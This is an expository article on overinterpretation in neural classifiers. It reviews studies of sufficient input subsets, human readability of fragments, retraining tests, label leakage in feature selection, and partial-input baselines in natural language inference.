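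Feng and colleagues tested people only on tasks with two-part inputs. They explain that they presented these tasks because a question of one or two words is obviously too short for a person to answer. They also shortened film reviews and quiz questions, with similar results. People might have done better on film reviews, because a single word can be enough to reveal whether a review is positive.

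### Longer excerpts and masked pictures

A later experiment on film reviews had the control group that the 2018 accuracy test lacked. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a BERT-based model in which one part selects a set percentage of the words in a review and the other predicts from those words whether the review is positive. They asked crowd workers to guess the sentiment of 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly, showing them the 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent of the words that the model had selected. Other workers saw the same number of words chosen at random. Dots of random length replaced the missing text to hide the length of the review, and none of the 110 workers saw the same review twice.

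With 10 percent of the words, people guessed correctly 61 percent of the time when the model had chosen the words and 63 percent of the time when the words were random. This gap is too small to mean much. Shen and colleagues report a significance test, but it compares which labels people chose, not how often they were right. With 40 percent of the words, chosen by the model, people recognised 76 percent of the negative reviews and 85 percent of the positive ones, compared with 63 and 79 percent when the words were random. Their accuracy levelled off at about this length.

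These excerpts were much longer than the fragments from 2018. Reviews in this dataset average 774 words, so a tenth of one is about 77 words, and people who read that much did only slightly better than chance. The model had learned to classify from selected words, whereas the workers had no practice. A selection that includes "life-affirming" but leaves out the "not" before it could mislead an unpractised reader. Shen and colleagues use this example to show why a model should consider the surrounding words when selecting words.

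In a smaller human test for the image study, Carter and colleagues asked four people to sort 100 CIFAR-10 images into the dataset's ten classes with 5, then 30, then 50 percent of the pixels visible. Their networks had classified each image correctly with at least 99 percent confidence, and backward selection determined which pixels stayed visible.

| Pixels visible | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
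| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |

For whole images, Carter and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 94 percent from a separate 2011 test that did not use the same four people, but the drop is far too large for the difference in participants to explain. The test of fragments also gave people an advantage, because they saw about twice as many pixels as a typical network needed. The smallest fragments that kept the networks 99 percent confident averaged between 2.2 and 2.5 percent of an image, depending on the network.

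Random guessing would have given 10 percent, and Carter and colleagues attribute the difference to cues such as colour. As in the 2018 study, people could extract a little information from the fragments, but much less than the networks did.

### Fragments that people can read

Many of the fragments in the 2019 beer-review study make immediate sense. Carter and colleagues gathered the sufficient input subsets from thousands of reviews and grouped those that shared many words. The table lists some frequent fragments from these groups and how often each occurred. All come from LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time.

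| Aspect | High rating | Low rating |
|---|---|---|
| Aroma | "creme brulee brulee" (3), "smell amazing wonderful" (2) | "vomit" (16), "awful" (15) |
| Appearance | "beautiful" (376), "gorgeous" (83) | "piss" (46), "unappealing" (12) |
| Palate | "perfect" (50), "smooth creamy" (27) | "watery" (302), "thin" (238) |

The small size of these fragments is not a sign of overinterpretation, because one word can provide most of the evidence in a text. A single pixel can hardly do the same for a photograph.

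The groups probably make the fragments as a whole look more sensible than they are. This kind of clustering algorithm leaves out items that don't resemble any others, and odd combinations of words are likely to be among them. Carter and colleagues also didn't ask readers to guess ratings from the fragments.

Some of the listed fragments are less reassuring. The researchers pooled the LSTM's results with those of a second, convolutional network, which processes three neighbouring words at a time. In the pooled results, the most common listed fragment for a bad aroma was "not", which occurred 247 times. If forced to choose, most people would probably guess that a review containing "not" is negative, but few would call the word evidence about how a beer smells.

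Another fragment, "delicious", was enough for a high aroma rating in 56 cases, all from the convolutional network. The word is easy to understand, but it is poor evidence about aroma because it describes taste. Carter and colleagues conclude that this network was worse at distinguishing praise for a beer's aroma from praise for its other qualities.

Other fragments make sense only to people who know the subject. The LSTM associated "rice" with a bad aroma, and the convolutional network did the same with "adjunct". Brewers use "adjunct" for rice, maize and other ingredients that replace some of the malt, often in cheap lagers that hobbyists dislike. A beer enthusiast would see the word as a hint of a low rating, but most other people would probably find it as meaningless as "did" in the question about Tesla.

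### When people choose the words

Researchers can also run the test in the other direction by letting people mark the evidence and checking whether it is enough for the model. For the beer reviews, annotators had selected the sentences that describe each aspect. Carter and colleagues call their measure the quality of human-selected sentences, or QHS:

$$\mathrm{QHS} = f(x_S) - f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted rating for the whole review and $f(x_S)$ is the prediction from the selected sentences alone. If a review gets 0.90 and its selected sentences get 0.55, QHS is −0.35, so the network relied on something outside those sentences.

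QHS varied widely between reviews. It tended to be higher when the network's own fragments overlapped more with the selected sentences. The correlation was 0.491, so a linear relationship with overlap accounts for about a quarter of the variation in QHS. Some relationship was expected, because selected sentences that contain an entire sufficient fragment have enough for a high rating unless their other words lower it.

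A low QHS may look like a symptom of overinterpretation, but it has other possible causes. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied a similar measure to six datasets in which people had marked the evidence. The marked words were often insufficient, and in five of the six datasets they were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for simpler ones. Their examples show how a score can go wrong:

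- The annotators sometimes left out necessary words. To check when the album *No Way Out* came out, a reader needs its title, which the marked text did not include.
- The model had not always learned the relevant rule. "Sits" and "laying" are enough to show that two descriptions of a man on a couch conflict, but the model lost almost all its confidence when it received only the marked words.
- A high score can be empty as well. One model labeled even a blank comment as free of personal attacks, so marking no words at all appeared to explain that decision almost perfectly.

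To correct for such defaults, Carton and colleagues compare the marked words with an empty text. Apart from limits that keep the result between 0 and 1, their corrected score is

$$\frac{f(x_S) - f(x_\varnothing)}{f(x) - f(x_\varnothing)}$$

where $x_\varnothing$ is the empty text and $f$ is the model's confidence in its original prediction. Suppose the confidence is 0.95 on the full text, 0.91 on the marked words and 0.90 on nothing. The marked words seem nearly sufficient, but they supply only a fifth of the confidence that the full text adds.

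Newer models also vary. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) calculated QHS with the sign reversed for four small language models. BERT tended to become less confident when it received only the marked words, while ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, tended to become more confident. Kamp and colleagues argue that the measure mainly captures how much the rest of the text affects the prediction. On this view, a low QHS shows that the model also uses other words, and someone still has to judge whether those words are a reasonable basis for the prediction.

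Medical records provide a more extreme case. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025), models had to identify where a patient's cancer had started. The words that people had marked as evidence covered about 4 percent of each report. Models trained on only those words did far worse than models trained on the reports with those words removed. This doesn't show that the marked words were meaningless, since there were few of them and the rest of a report may well repeat the diagnosis in other forms. Similarly, people may do badly on a model's two or three chosen words partly because there are so few of them.

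### What should count as meaningful to a person?

These experiments use different standards of meaning, and a fragment can pass one and fail another.

The 2018 crowd test, the film-review test and the image test all measured whether people could give the right answer. This standard is objective, but it counts lucky guesses and useful defaults as successes. It also ignores how sure people are, which matters because overinterpretation is about confident decisions. If a worker hesitantly picks "contradiction" and is right, that does not show that a model's 98 percent confidence was justified. Feng and colleagues say that people could not answer from such fragments with high confidence, but they report only accuracy. *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) comes closer to measuring confidence by having annotators rate whether they would be unable, probably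 able or definitely able to make the correct prediction from the selected words alone.

Another standard, suggested by the definition of overinterpretation, is whether people judge the words to be relevant. This would rule out "delicious" as evidence about aroma, even though people might guess the right rating from it. Such judgements vary a great deal. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), annotators looked for common themes in groups of sentences that strongly activated the same part of the model. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 groups, while another found 40 patterns in 25 groups. The annotators may have imagined some of these patterns.

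People also fill in missing context. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, participants rated how much a sentence made sense and how easily they could think of a context for it, and the two ratings were highly correlated. They then rated the sentence again after reading a context written by a language model. A similar design would suit fragments, because a word that looks random alone may make sense once the reader sees the text it came from. But the full text also reveals the answer, and once readers know the answer, almost any word can seem relevant.

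A third standard is whether people can learn to use a cue with practice. The networks learned from many labeled examples, but participants in the image study received no training images, and the crowd studies did not teach their workers which fragments went with which labels. The experiments therefore show that people do not readily understand many fragments, but they do not show that people cannot learn to understand them. Researchers could test whether people can learn by showing them several hundred fragments with the correct labels and then measuring their accuracy on new ones. If people still failed where a newly trained model succeeded, that would be good evidence that the fragments contain a signal people cannot learn to use.

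Learning to read a cue would not make it a good reason for a decision. For example, anyone could learn in a minute to guess a diagnosis from the rulers in photographs of moles, even though a ruler is not a symptom.

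## Are the fragments signals in the data or quirks of one model?

A fragment that one network classifies with high confidence may reflect a real pattern in the data or only a quirk of that network. To find out which, Carter and colleagues used the retraining test, in which they trained new networks on fragments alone and tested them on fragments of unseen images.

### The retraining test on images

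They started with a network trained on full CIFAR-10 images and ran BackSelect on every image in the training and test sets. From each image they kept the 5 percent of pixels that the search masked last, about 51 out of 1,024, and set the rest to zero. This fixed size is about twice that of a typical sufficient input subset. They then trained new networks to predict the true class from the training fragments. As a control, they trained other new networks the same way on a random 5 percent of each image's pixels.

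The table shows the percentage accuracy of three standard types of image network, averaged over five networks of each type. Each network was tested on the same kind of input it was trained on.

| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52 | 92.49 | 50.25 |
| ResNet18 | 95.17 | 94.96 | 51.27 |
| VGG16 | 93.69 | 92.60 | 53.66 |

ResNet18's accuracy fell by only 0.21 percentage points when 95 percent of every image was removed. Carter and colleagues concluded that the selected pixels are valid statistical signals in the dataset, and that overconfidence alone cannot explain the original networks' behaviour.

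The 51 random pixels also contain a good deal of information about the class, since guessing among ten classes would give only 10 percent accuracy. Networks trained on full images could not use this information and scored about 10 percent on random pixels.

The same experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, used a tenth of the pixels. Inception v3, a larger network, classified 77.2 percent of full images correctly. New copies trained on the selected pixels reached 71.4 percent, and Carter and colleagues report in their supplement that random pixels gave 64.5 percent. Selecting the pixels added only about seven points, compared with more than forty for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. A tenth of one of these images is nearly 9,000 pixels, and a person might well recognise the object from that many pixels chosen at random. The human test covered only CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence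 of signals that people cannot read.

### Giving the fragments to another model

A more direct way to look for quirks is to show one model's fragments to a second model trained on full inputs. On CIFAR-10, the second models did poorly. The ResNet18 that had selected the pixels classified 94.8 percent of the test fragments correctly, while another ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting point, classified 25.8 percent correctly. A ResNet20 reached 29.2 percent and a VGG16 27.5 percent.

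Yet Carter and colleagues write that the selected pixels "did not contain model-specific features". They base this on another retraining test, in which new networks trained on fragments selected by a different type of network did about as well as those trained on fragments from their own type.

The two results are compatible. A network trained on full images cannot classify another network's fragments, but a new network can learn to. Carter and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that are each enough to identify the class, and that every network learns its own selection of them. If so, the fragments are signals in the data, and which ones a network relies on is a quirk of that network. But new networks could also succeed because of how the search selects pixels.

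For text, the evidence is mixed. In 2019, Carter and colleagues trained an LSTM and a convolutional network to predict aroma ratings from beer reviews. The two were about equally accurate, with correlations of 0.756 and 0.741 between predicted and actual ratings. But when each network received fragments that were sufficient for the other to reach the rating threshold, its own rating typically fell short.

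This failure does not mean the fragments were gibberish. "Delicious", for instance, was a fragment only for the convolutional network, perhaps because the LSTM was better at distinguishing taste from smell. The test was also strict. With a threshold of 0.85, a predicted rating of 0.80 counted as a failure.

Feng and colleagues found the opposite for sentence pairs. They took fifty sentences shortened with the BiMPM network from each of the three SNLI classes and gave them to a different network, the Decomposable Attention Model. It made the same prediction for 122 of the 150 (81.3 percent).

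SNLI has three classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so agreement by luck is more likely for SNLI. A simple correction is to ask how far each result lies between guessing and a perfect score. If $a$ is the observed rate and $g$ the rate expected from guessing, this is

$$\frac{a-g}{1-g}$$

It comes to 72 percent for SNLI and between 18 and 21 percent for CIFAR-10, so luck does not explain the gap.

Part of the explanation may be that words transfer more easily than pixels. "Sleeping" is the same word wherever it appears, and two networks trained on the same sentences will have seen it in the same contexts, while a blue pixel near the left edge has no such consistent meaning. The SNLI test was also more lenient than the one on beer reviews, because it counted predictions at any confidence level and let the second network see the full description of the scene. Feng and colleagues report no comparison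 with randomly chosen words, so it is hard to know how remarkable 81.3 percent is.

### Fragments of questions across seeds, architectures and datasets

A larger study, *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and DuBois, 2020), did include random words. It applied input reduction to three question-answering models: DrQA, which Feng and colleagues had used, and the pre-trained models BERT and XLNet. As in the 2018 experiments, it removed words from the question but not from the passage.

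Longpre and colleagues tested several explanations for the fragments. If models produced them because they had seen too little language or estimated their own uncertainty poorly, pre-trained models should have done better, but they did not. BERT's fragments of SQuAD questions averaged 2.32 words and XLNet's 2.65, compared with 2.04 for DrQA's and 11.54 for the full questions. BERT was more confident on the fragment than on the full question in 85 percent of cases.

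If the fragments were accidents of training, models with different random seeds should keep different words. The seed determines a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. To compare two fragments $X$ and $Y$, Longpre and colleagues used a version of Jaccard similarity that allows for repeated words:

$$J(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i \min(X_i, Y_i)}{\sum_i \max(X_i, Y_i)}$$

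Here $X_i$ is the number of times word $i$ occurs in $X$. The fragments "news cinema" and "news" share one word out of two, so their similarity is 50 percent.

Fragments from ten models trained on SQuAD with different seeds, compared in five pairs, were 57.1 percent similar on average and identical in 33.6 percent of cases. Fragments of similar length made by deleting words at random were 13.8 percent similar and identical in 0.9 percent of cases. Changing the architecture reduced the overlap. BERT's fragments were 32.1 percent similar to DrQA's and 29.8 percent similar to XLNet's. Longpre and colleagues call this a "perplexing invariance", which is too strong a phrase for an overlap of about 30 percent, though that overlap is clearly more than chance.

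They then changed the training data. The questions in their six datasets include ones written by crowd workers, trivia questions, clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and search engine queries. If models had picked up oddities in how people wrote one dataset's questions, models trained on another dataset should keep different words. For SQuAD questions, BERT models trained on other datasets kept fragments that were on average 35.0 percent similar to those of the SQuAD model, compared with 12.8 percent for random words. The difference was smaller for the *Jeopardy!* clues, at 16.0 against 11.6 percent. Across BERT and XLNet, the fragments were more similar than random words in 59 of 60 comparisons. The exception was an XLNet model trained on SQuAD and applied to the *Jeopardy!* clues.

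Two fragments can share few words and still lead to the same answer, so Longpre and colleagues also gave one model's fragments to models trained on other datasets. The fragments came from a BERT model trained on SQuAD. The next table shows the F1 scores on SQuAD questions of five BERT models that were not trained on SQuAD.

| Trained on | Full question | Fragment | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
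| NewsQA | 78.16 | 61.32 | 22.78 |
| Natural Questions | 75.28 | 55.15 | 23.28 |
| HotpotQA | 71.52 | 49.52 | 21.09 |
| TriviaQA | 54.64 | 34.25 | 15.21 |
| SearchQA | 40.25 | 24.84 | 11.92 |

Each model did much better with the fragment than with the same number of random words. Across all pairs of datasets, the fragments closed 46.6 percent of the gap between random words and full questions. None of these models had trained on fragments, so they must have used something they learned from ordinary questions.

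The models may have used fairly ordinary cues. In the example that opens the paper, the question asks for the name of the United Kingdom's only remaining news cinema, and the fragment is "news". The passage describes the Classic as the country's "last surviving news cinema", so a search for "news" would land right next to the answer, even though Longpre and colleagues call the fragment nonsensical for humans. Keyword matching works in all six datasets because every question has an answer that appears word for word in its passage. The most common words in the SQuAD fragments, apart from the question mark, were "what", "who", "how" and "when", and "when" narrows the possible answers considerably if the passage contains only one date. Transfer between datasets is therefore evidence against reliance on the quirks of one dataset, but the models could still be using shortcuts that work for this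 whole type of task.

People answered the fragments less accurately than the models did. They got 32 percent of BERT's fragments exactly right, compared with 17 percent for random words and 82 percent for full questions.

Some of the fragments contained no signal because they were empty. Longpre and colleagues report that an empty question was the most common result for SQuAD, at 40 percent. In those cases the model chose its answer from the passage alone, and the sufficient input subsets procedure would have returned no fragment. The 40 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the random baseline. An empty question is still empty when the words are chosen at random, so the SQuAD model should have repeated its original answer at least 40 percent of the time. Given its F1 of 87.7 on full questions, it should have scored about 35 on the random versions, but it scored only 26.4. The baseline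 may have left out the empty questions.

### Penalising confidence on the fragments

Longpre and colleagues also asked whether models would be better off without this behaviour. If the fragments are harmful quirks, a model that learns to distrust them should do better on unfamiliar data. They trained BERT on equal numbers of normal questions and fragments. On the normal questions it learned to answer as usual. On the fragments it earned a reward for uncertainty, measured by the entropy $H$ of its output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The quantity to minimise was

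$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{QA}} + C - \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{QA}}$ is the usual loss, the sum runs over the fragments $\tilde{x}$, and $C$ and $\lambda$ are constants set to 10 and 0.1.

The penalty made the fragments longer, and people could now answer 43.5 percent of them exactly. But the models did not get better at answering questions. The table shows the change in F1 compared with ordinary training, with 95 percent confidence intervals where Longpre and colleagues give them. Adversarial SQuAD is a version of SQuAD with a misleading sentence added to each passage.

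| Trained on | Same dataset | Other datasets | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | −0.8 | −1.5 ± 2.3 | +3.1 |
| HotpotQA | +0.6 | −0.6 ± 1.2 | +1.0 |
| NewsQA | −0.9 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.8 |
| Natural Questions | +0.9 | −2.9 ± 3.5 | −0.9 |
| TriviaQA | −0.6 | −4.1 ± 2.8 | −1.1 |
| SearchQA | −0.5 | −5.9 ± 2.9 | −4.0 |
| Average | −0.2 | −2.7 ± 1.1 | −0.6 |

On other datasets the average loss is clear, although the interval includes zero for three of the six training sets. Longpre and colleagues infer that the fragments may relate, at least partly, to useful signals that carry over to new data. This fits the keyword example, since a model that learns to be unsure when it is given "news" next to "news cinema" loses a helpful signal.

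The loss may also have a more general cause. Half the training examples now pushed the model towards uncertainty, which might do some damage whichever words the fragments contained. A comparison run that penalised confidence on randomly shortened questions would show how much of the loss comes from these particular fragments. The result still counts against the simple view that overinterpretation is a defect and that removing it makes a model more robust.

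### A retraining test with language models

In 2022, Li and colleagues applied the retraining test to language models. They extracted sufficient input subsets, trained models on them, and compared the results with those of models trained in other ways. They did this for their three software tasks and for GPT, BERT and XLNet on eight standard language tasks. They concluded that overinterpretation is "prevalent" in pre-trained language models.

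These are XLNet's scores on four of the eight tasks. MNLI consists of sentence pairs similar to those in SNLI, and SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews. RTE also tests whether one text follows from another, and CoLA tests whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

| Training | MNLI | SST-2 | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% masking | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 40% masking | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
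| 80% masking | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Sufficient input subsets | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Over all eight tasks, models trained on the subsets scored 3 to 5 points lower than models trained with 15 percent masking. If each score came from a model that saw only a few words, this would be striking evidence that the fragments are signals in the data. But the experiment has several problems.

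The most serious problem is that Li and colleagues label the masking rates as part of pre-training but interpret the results as if the models had lost that share of the input when they made their decisions. In pre-training, BERT learns to guess hidden words, typically 15 percent of a text, but afterwards it normally receives complete texts. A model that was pre-trained with 80 percent of the words hidden and then did well on full sentences made its decisions from the whole input, not from a fifth of it. It is also unclear what the rates mean for GPT and XLNet, whose pre-training does not consist of filling in masked words. The table has no row for a model without masking, so the 0.90 and 0.97 that the subsets have to match are also results for masked training.

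The CoLA result is suspicious for another reason. Deleting most of a sentence normally destroys its grammar, so the few remaining words should reveal little about whether the original was acceptable, yet the score hardly changed. Perhaps the models were tested on full sentences, or perhaps the choice of which words to keep revealed the answer.

Li and colleagues describe the subsets as extremely sparse but do not report their sizes, apart from examples and one plot for MNLI. They also did not train any model on the same number of random words. In Carter's experiment on images, the equivalent control accounted for more than half of the accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about nine tenths on ImageNet.

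They also use a generous threshold for a small loss, counting scores as similar if they differ by no more than 10 points. One summarising system, CODE-NN, fell from 0.25 to 0.18 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a summary matches one written by a person. That 7-point drop is within the limit, but it is more than a quarter of the original score.

Li and colleagues surveyed five experienced developers to support the claim that people cannot read what remains after masking. All five said they could not understand a masked query, and none could find the code for the masked query "L the ON". One example and five people are weak evidence, and that query seems exceptionally hard. The study usefully raised the question for language models, but its scores are poor evidence that the fragments contain real signals.

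### How the choice of words can give away the label

Even a clean retraining test is open to label leakage. The search selects fragments using the class that the original model predicted, so its choices can carry information about that class into the retraining data.

Suppose every text in a dataset contains both "the" and "of", so the presence of either word is no evidence of whether a text belongs to class A or class B. A classifier uses sensible evidence to label the full texts and is right 95 percent of the time. But it also labels "the" alone as A and "of" alone as B, a quirk that tests on complete texts would not reveal.

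Now someone runs input reduction. When the classifier has predicted A, deleting "of" costs no confidence in A and may even raise it, so "of" goes and the search can end with "the". When the classifier has predicted B, the search can end with "of" in the same way. If this happens every time, 1,000 test texts, half from each class, produce these fragments:

| Fragment | Texts from class A | Texts from class B |
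|---|---|---|
| the | 475 | 25 |
| of | 25 | 475 |

A new model trained on such fragments will learn that "the" means A and "of" means B, and it will be right 95 percent of the time. In symbols,

$$P(A \mid \text{the text contains "the"}) = 0.5$$

$$P(A \mid \text{the search kept "the"}) = 0.95$$

The new model has learned to use the search's choice of fragments, which reveals the first classifier's prediction for the full text. Fragments that reflect only a quirk of the first classifier can therefore pass a test meant to detect such quirks.

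Images allow even more ways for this to happen. Every CIFAR-10 image has pixels at the same 1,024 positions, but the search selects which 51 remain visible. Ten distinguishable patterns of positions would be enough to signal the ten classes, whatever the pixels' colours.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed an extreme case with handwritten digits. They used L2X, a method that jointly trains one network to select pixels and another to predict the digit from them. The pair still reached 96.0 percent accuracy when limited to one pixel per image, although no single pixel contains that much information about a digit. The first network had identified the digit from the full image and passed it to the second through the position of the selected pixel.

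They also proved that such training rewards this. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training penalises every additional feature, the best solution uses at most one feature per example. The choice of features can also reveal things other than the class. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting whether a patient will die. A selecting network can leave out the blood test and pick only the more useful scan, and the second network can infer the blood test result from that choice.

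The proofs do not apply to backward selection, which searches for features that suffice for a fixed network. No second network is trained alongside it that could learn a shared code, so leakage would have to arise as a by-product, as in the example of "the" and "of". But Jethani and colleagues also warn about ROAR, an earlier benchmark that retrains a model on masked inputs much as Carter's test does. They point out that if the selection encodes predictions, the retrained model can learn the encoding.

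### Does the image experiment rule out leakage?

Carter and colleagues ran the search for the class that the original network predicted, not for the true class, so that misclassified images would not gain information about the true class. The search can still leak the predicted class, which for ResNet18 is the true class in 95 percent of test images.

If leakage caused the high scores, a new network should be about as accurate as the network that selected its pixels, whereas the new network's own abilities should matter more if the pixels were ordinary evidence. The supplement by Carter and colleagues gives results for different pairs of networks, which allow a comparison. The last row gives the accuracy of each type of network when trained on full images.

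| Pixels selected by | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| ResNet18 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| VGG16 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |
| None (full images) | 92.52 | 95.17 | 93.69 |

Accuracy depends almost entirely on which network selected the pixels. ResNet20 gets 92.52 percent with complete images and 94.88 percent with a twentieth of each image's pixels when the more accurate ResNet18 selects them. The selection itself probably adds information, since ResNet20 does better with fewer pixels. ResNet18 drops to 92.53 percent on pixels selected by the less accurate ResNet20.

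The ImageNet results also hint at leakage. Besides ordinary accuracy, Carter and colleagues report how often the true class was among a network's five best guesses. On this measure, Inception v3 did better with random pixels (85.4 percent) than with selected ones (83.7 percent). Leakage could produce this reversal because a selection that reveals the original network's first choice helps with the first guess but not with the other four, while random pixels may show more of the scene.

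Neither pattern proves leakage, because the search might instead remove misleading pixels and leave cleaner evidence behind. However, the search can identify misleading pixels only by reference to the predicted class, so this explanation is similar to leakage.

The supplement also reports that networks trained on fragments did poorly on full images. A ResNet18 trained on selected pixels was right 20.9 percent of the time, and one trained on random pixels 26.1 percent. For VGG16, the network trained on selected pixels did better. As Carter and colleagues note, a full image looks nothing like what these networks had learned from, so poor accuracy was to be expected. It therefore doesn't show that the networks trained on selected pixels had learned to read the positions of visible pixels, though that would also make them fail on full images, where every pixel is visible.

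### A control that would help

Jethani and colleagues propose a check called EVAL-X. It trains a separate model, the evaluator, on randomly chosen parts of the inputs:

$$\max_{q} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, \mathbb{E}_{r} \big[ \log q(y \mid x_r) \big]$$

Here $q$ is the evaluator, $x_r$ is the input with only the features in $r$ visible, and a coin toss for each feature decides whether it belongs to $r$. Because the coin tosses do not depend on the class, the evaluator can learn only from the values of the visible features, not from which features are visible. It receives the selected fragments only after this training.

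In the example above, the evaluator would see "the" equally often in texts from both classes and give each class a probability of 0.5. The retrained model's 95 percent would fall to chance level. A word such as "superb" would still help predict the class, because it is more common in positive reviews regardless of how the words are picked.

Carter and colleagues had nearly everything they needed to test for leakage: the selected subsets, and networks trained on random 5 percent subsets of pixels. Those networks scored between 50 and 54 percent on other random subsets, but neither the paper nor the supplement reports their accuracy on the selected ones, so the experiment does not rule out leakage. Until someone runs this test, leakage could explain any ResNet18 accuracy above the roughly 51 percent from random pixels.

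For text, the random samples shown to the evaluator should be as short as the fragments. If a coin toss decided whether to keep each word, the evaluator would see about half of each text and almost never just one word from a long review. Its results on one-word fragments would be little better than extrapolation.

The evaluator's probabilities also matter more than its accuracy. Suppose "but" occurs in slightly more texts of class A and "and" in slightly more of class B, so that each word alone indicates its class with a probability of 0.51. If a search keeps "but" whenever the original model predicts A and "and" whenever it predicts B, the fragments will again match the true class 95 percent of the time. The evaluator will classify that 95 percent correctly even though it has learned no code, but with a probability of only 0.51. The words carry a real signal that is far too weak to justify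 a confident decision.

The same effect may inflate agreement between models. If two networks trained on SNLI share many slight leanings of this kind, they will often give the same label to a fragment that the search picked to suit one of them. Feng's 81.3 percent counts only labels, so it could reflect either strong evidence in the words or a weak leaning that both networks have learned.

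## How much can a model predict from partial or scrambled text?

Researchers can avoid label leakage by deciding in advance which part of every example to keep. If a model trained on that part alone, called a partial-input baseline, does better than guessing, the part must carry information about the label. The best-known partial-input baselines come from natural language inference, the task behind SNLI. Researchers call the description the premise and the second sentence the hypothesis.

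### Half of a sentence pair

The label describes how two sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone should not reveal it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this with fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. The last column shows the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

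| Dataset | Study | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0 | 34.3 |
| SNLI | Poliak and colleagues | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | Gururangan and colleagues | 53.9 | 35.4 |
| MultiNLI | Poliak and colleagues | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SICK | Poliak and colleagues | 56.9 | 56.9 |

The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. It gained most relative to that baseline on SNLI and MultiNLI, for which crowd workers had written the hypotheses. It did no better than the baseline on SICK, where people only labeled ready-made sentence pairs.

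The SNLI workers saw a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They often wrote the true sentence by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", and the one that might be true by adding a reason or a purpose, which also made it longer. For the false one, they often wrote that nobody was there or that the person was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" also became a sign of a false sentence, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example of a true sentence was "There are animals outdoors".

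### How a word comes to predict a label

Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word $w$ points to a label $\ell$ by counting:

$$P(\ell \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, \ell)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

In their SNLI counts, 88 percent of the 108 hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions, compared with about one in three hypotheses without the word. All 52 hypotheses containing "nobody" were contradictions.

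Few hypotheses contain such a telling word, but weaker cues can add up. Suppose that three words in a sentence each raise the probability of a contradiction from 1/3 to 1/2 on their own. In terms of odds, each word raises them from 1:2 to 1:1, so it doubles them. If the words are independent of each other within each class, the three together give

$$\frac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 4$$

Odds of 4 to 1 equal a probability of 0.8, so a model can have good reason to be fairly confident about a sentence in which no single word looks like a strong clue.

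Gururangan and colleagues then tested whether models that receive both sentences use these cues too. They called a test example easy if fastText had classified its hypothesis correctly and hard if it had not. DIIN, the strongest of the three models they tested, got 93.4 percent of the easy SNLI examples right and 72.7 percent of the hard ones. They took this as a sign that the models rely heavily on the cues, but the easy examples may also involve simpler inferences, such as concluding from a sentence about a dog that there is an animal.

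*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) addressed the same question by editing premises so that the correct label changed. The tested models still used the premise, even when the hypothesis contained a strong cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. So a successful baseline shows that a cue exists, but researchers have to check separately whether a given model uses it.

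Deleting the easy examples would introduce new cues into the dataset. If someone removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would occur mostly in the other two classes and become a cue for them. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing cues across the labels instead.

### Balancing out the cues in arguments

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) did this for a test of reasoning. Each example has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are assumptions that link the reason to a conclusion. For the claim "you should take an umbrella" and the reason "it is raining", the right warrant is "it is bad to get wet" and the wrong one is "it is good to get wet". In the best of twenty runs, BERT chose the right warrant 77 percent of the time, close to untrained people's 80 percent.

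The strongest single cue was "not". In 64 percent of examples it occurred in only one of the warrants, and that warrant was the right one 61 percent of the time. Someone who always picked the warrant with "not", and otherwise guessed, would have an accuracy of

$$0.64 \times 0.61 + 0.36 \times 0.5 \approx 0.57$$

On the test set alone, the same rule gives only about 0.52. Yet when BERT received the warrants without the claim or the reason, it reached 71 percent in its best run, with a median of 67.5 percent. It must have relied mostly on something other than the presence of "not". Niven and Kao found other cues in common words such as "is" and "do" and in pairs such as "will not", though each was weaker overall.

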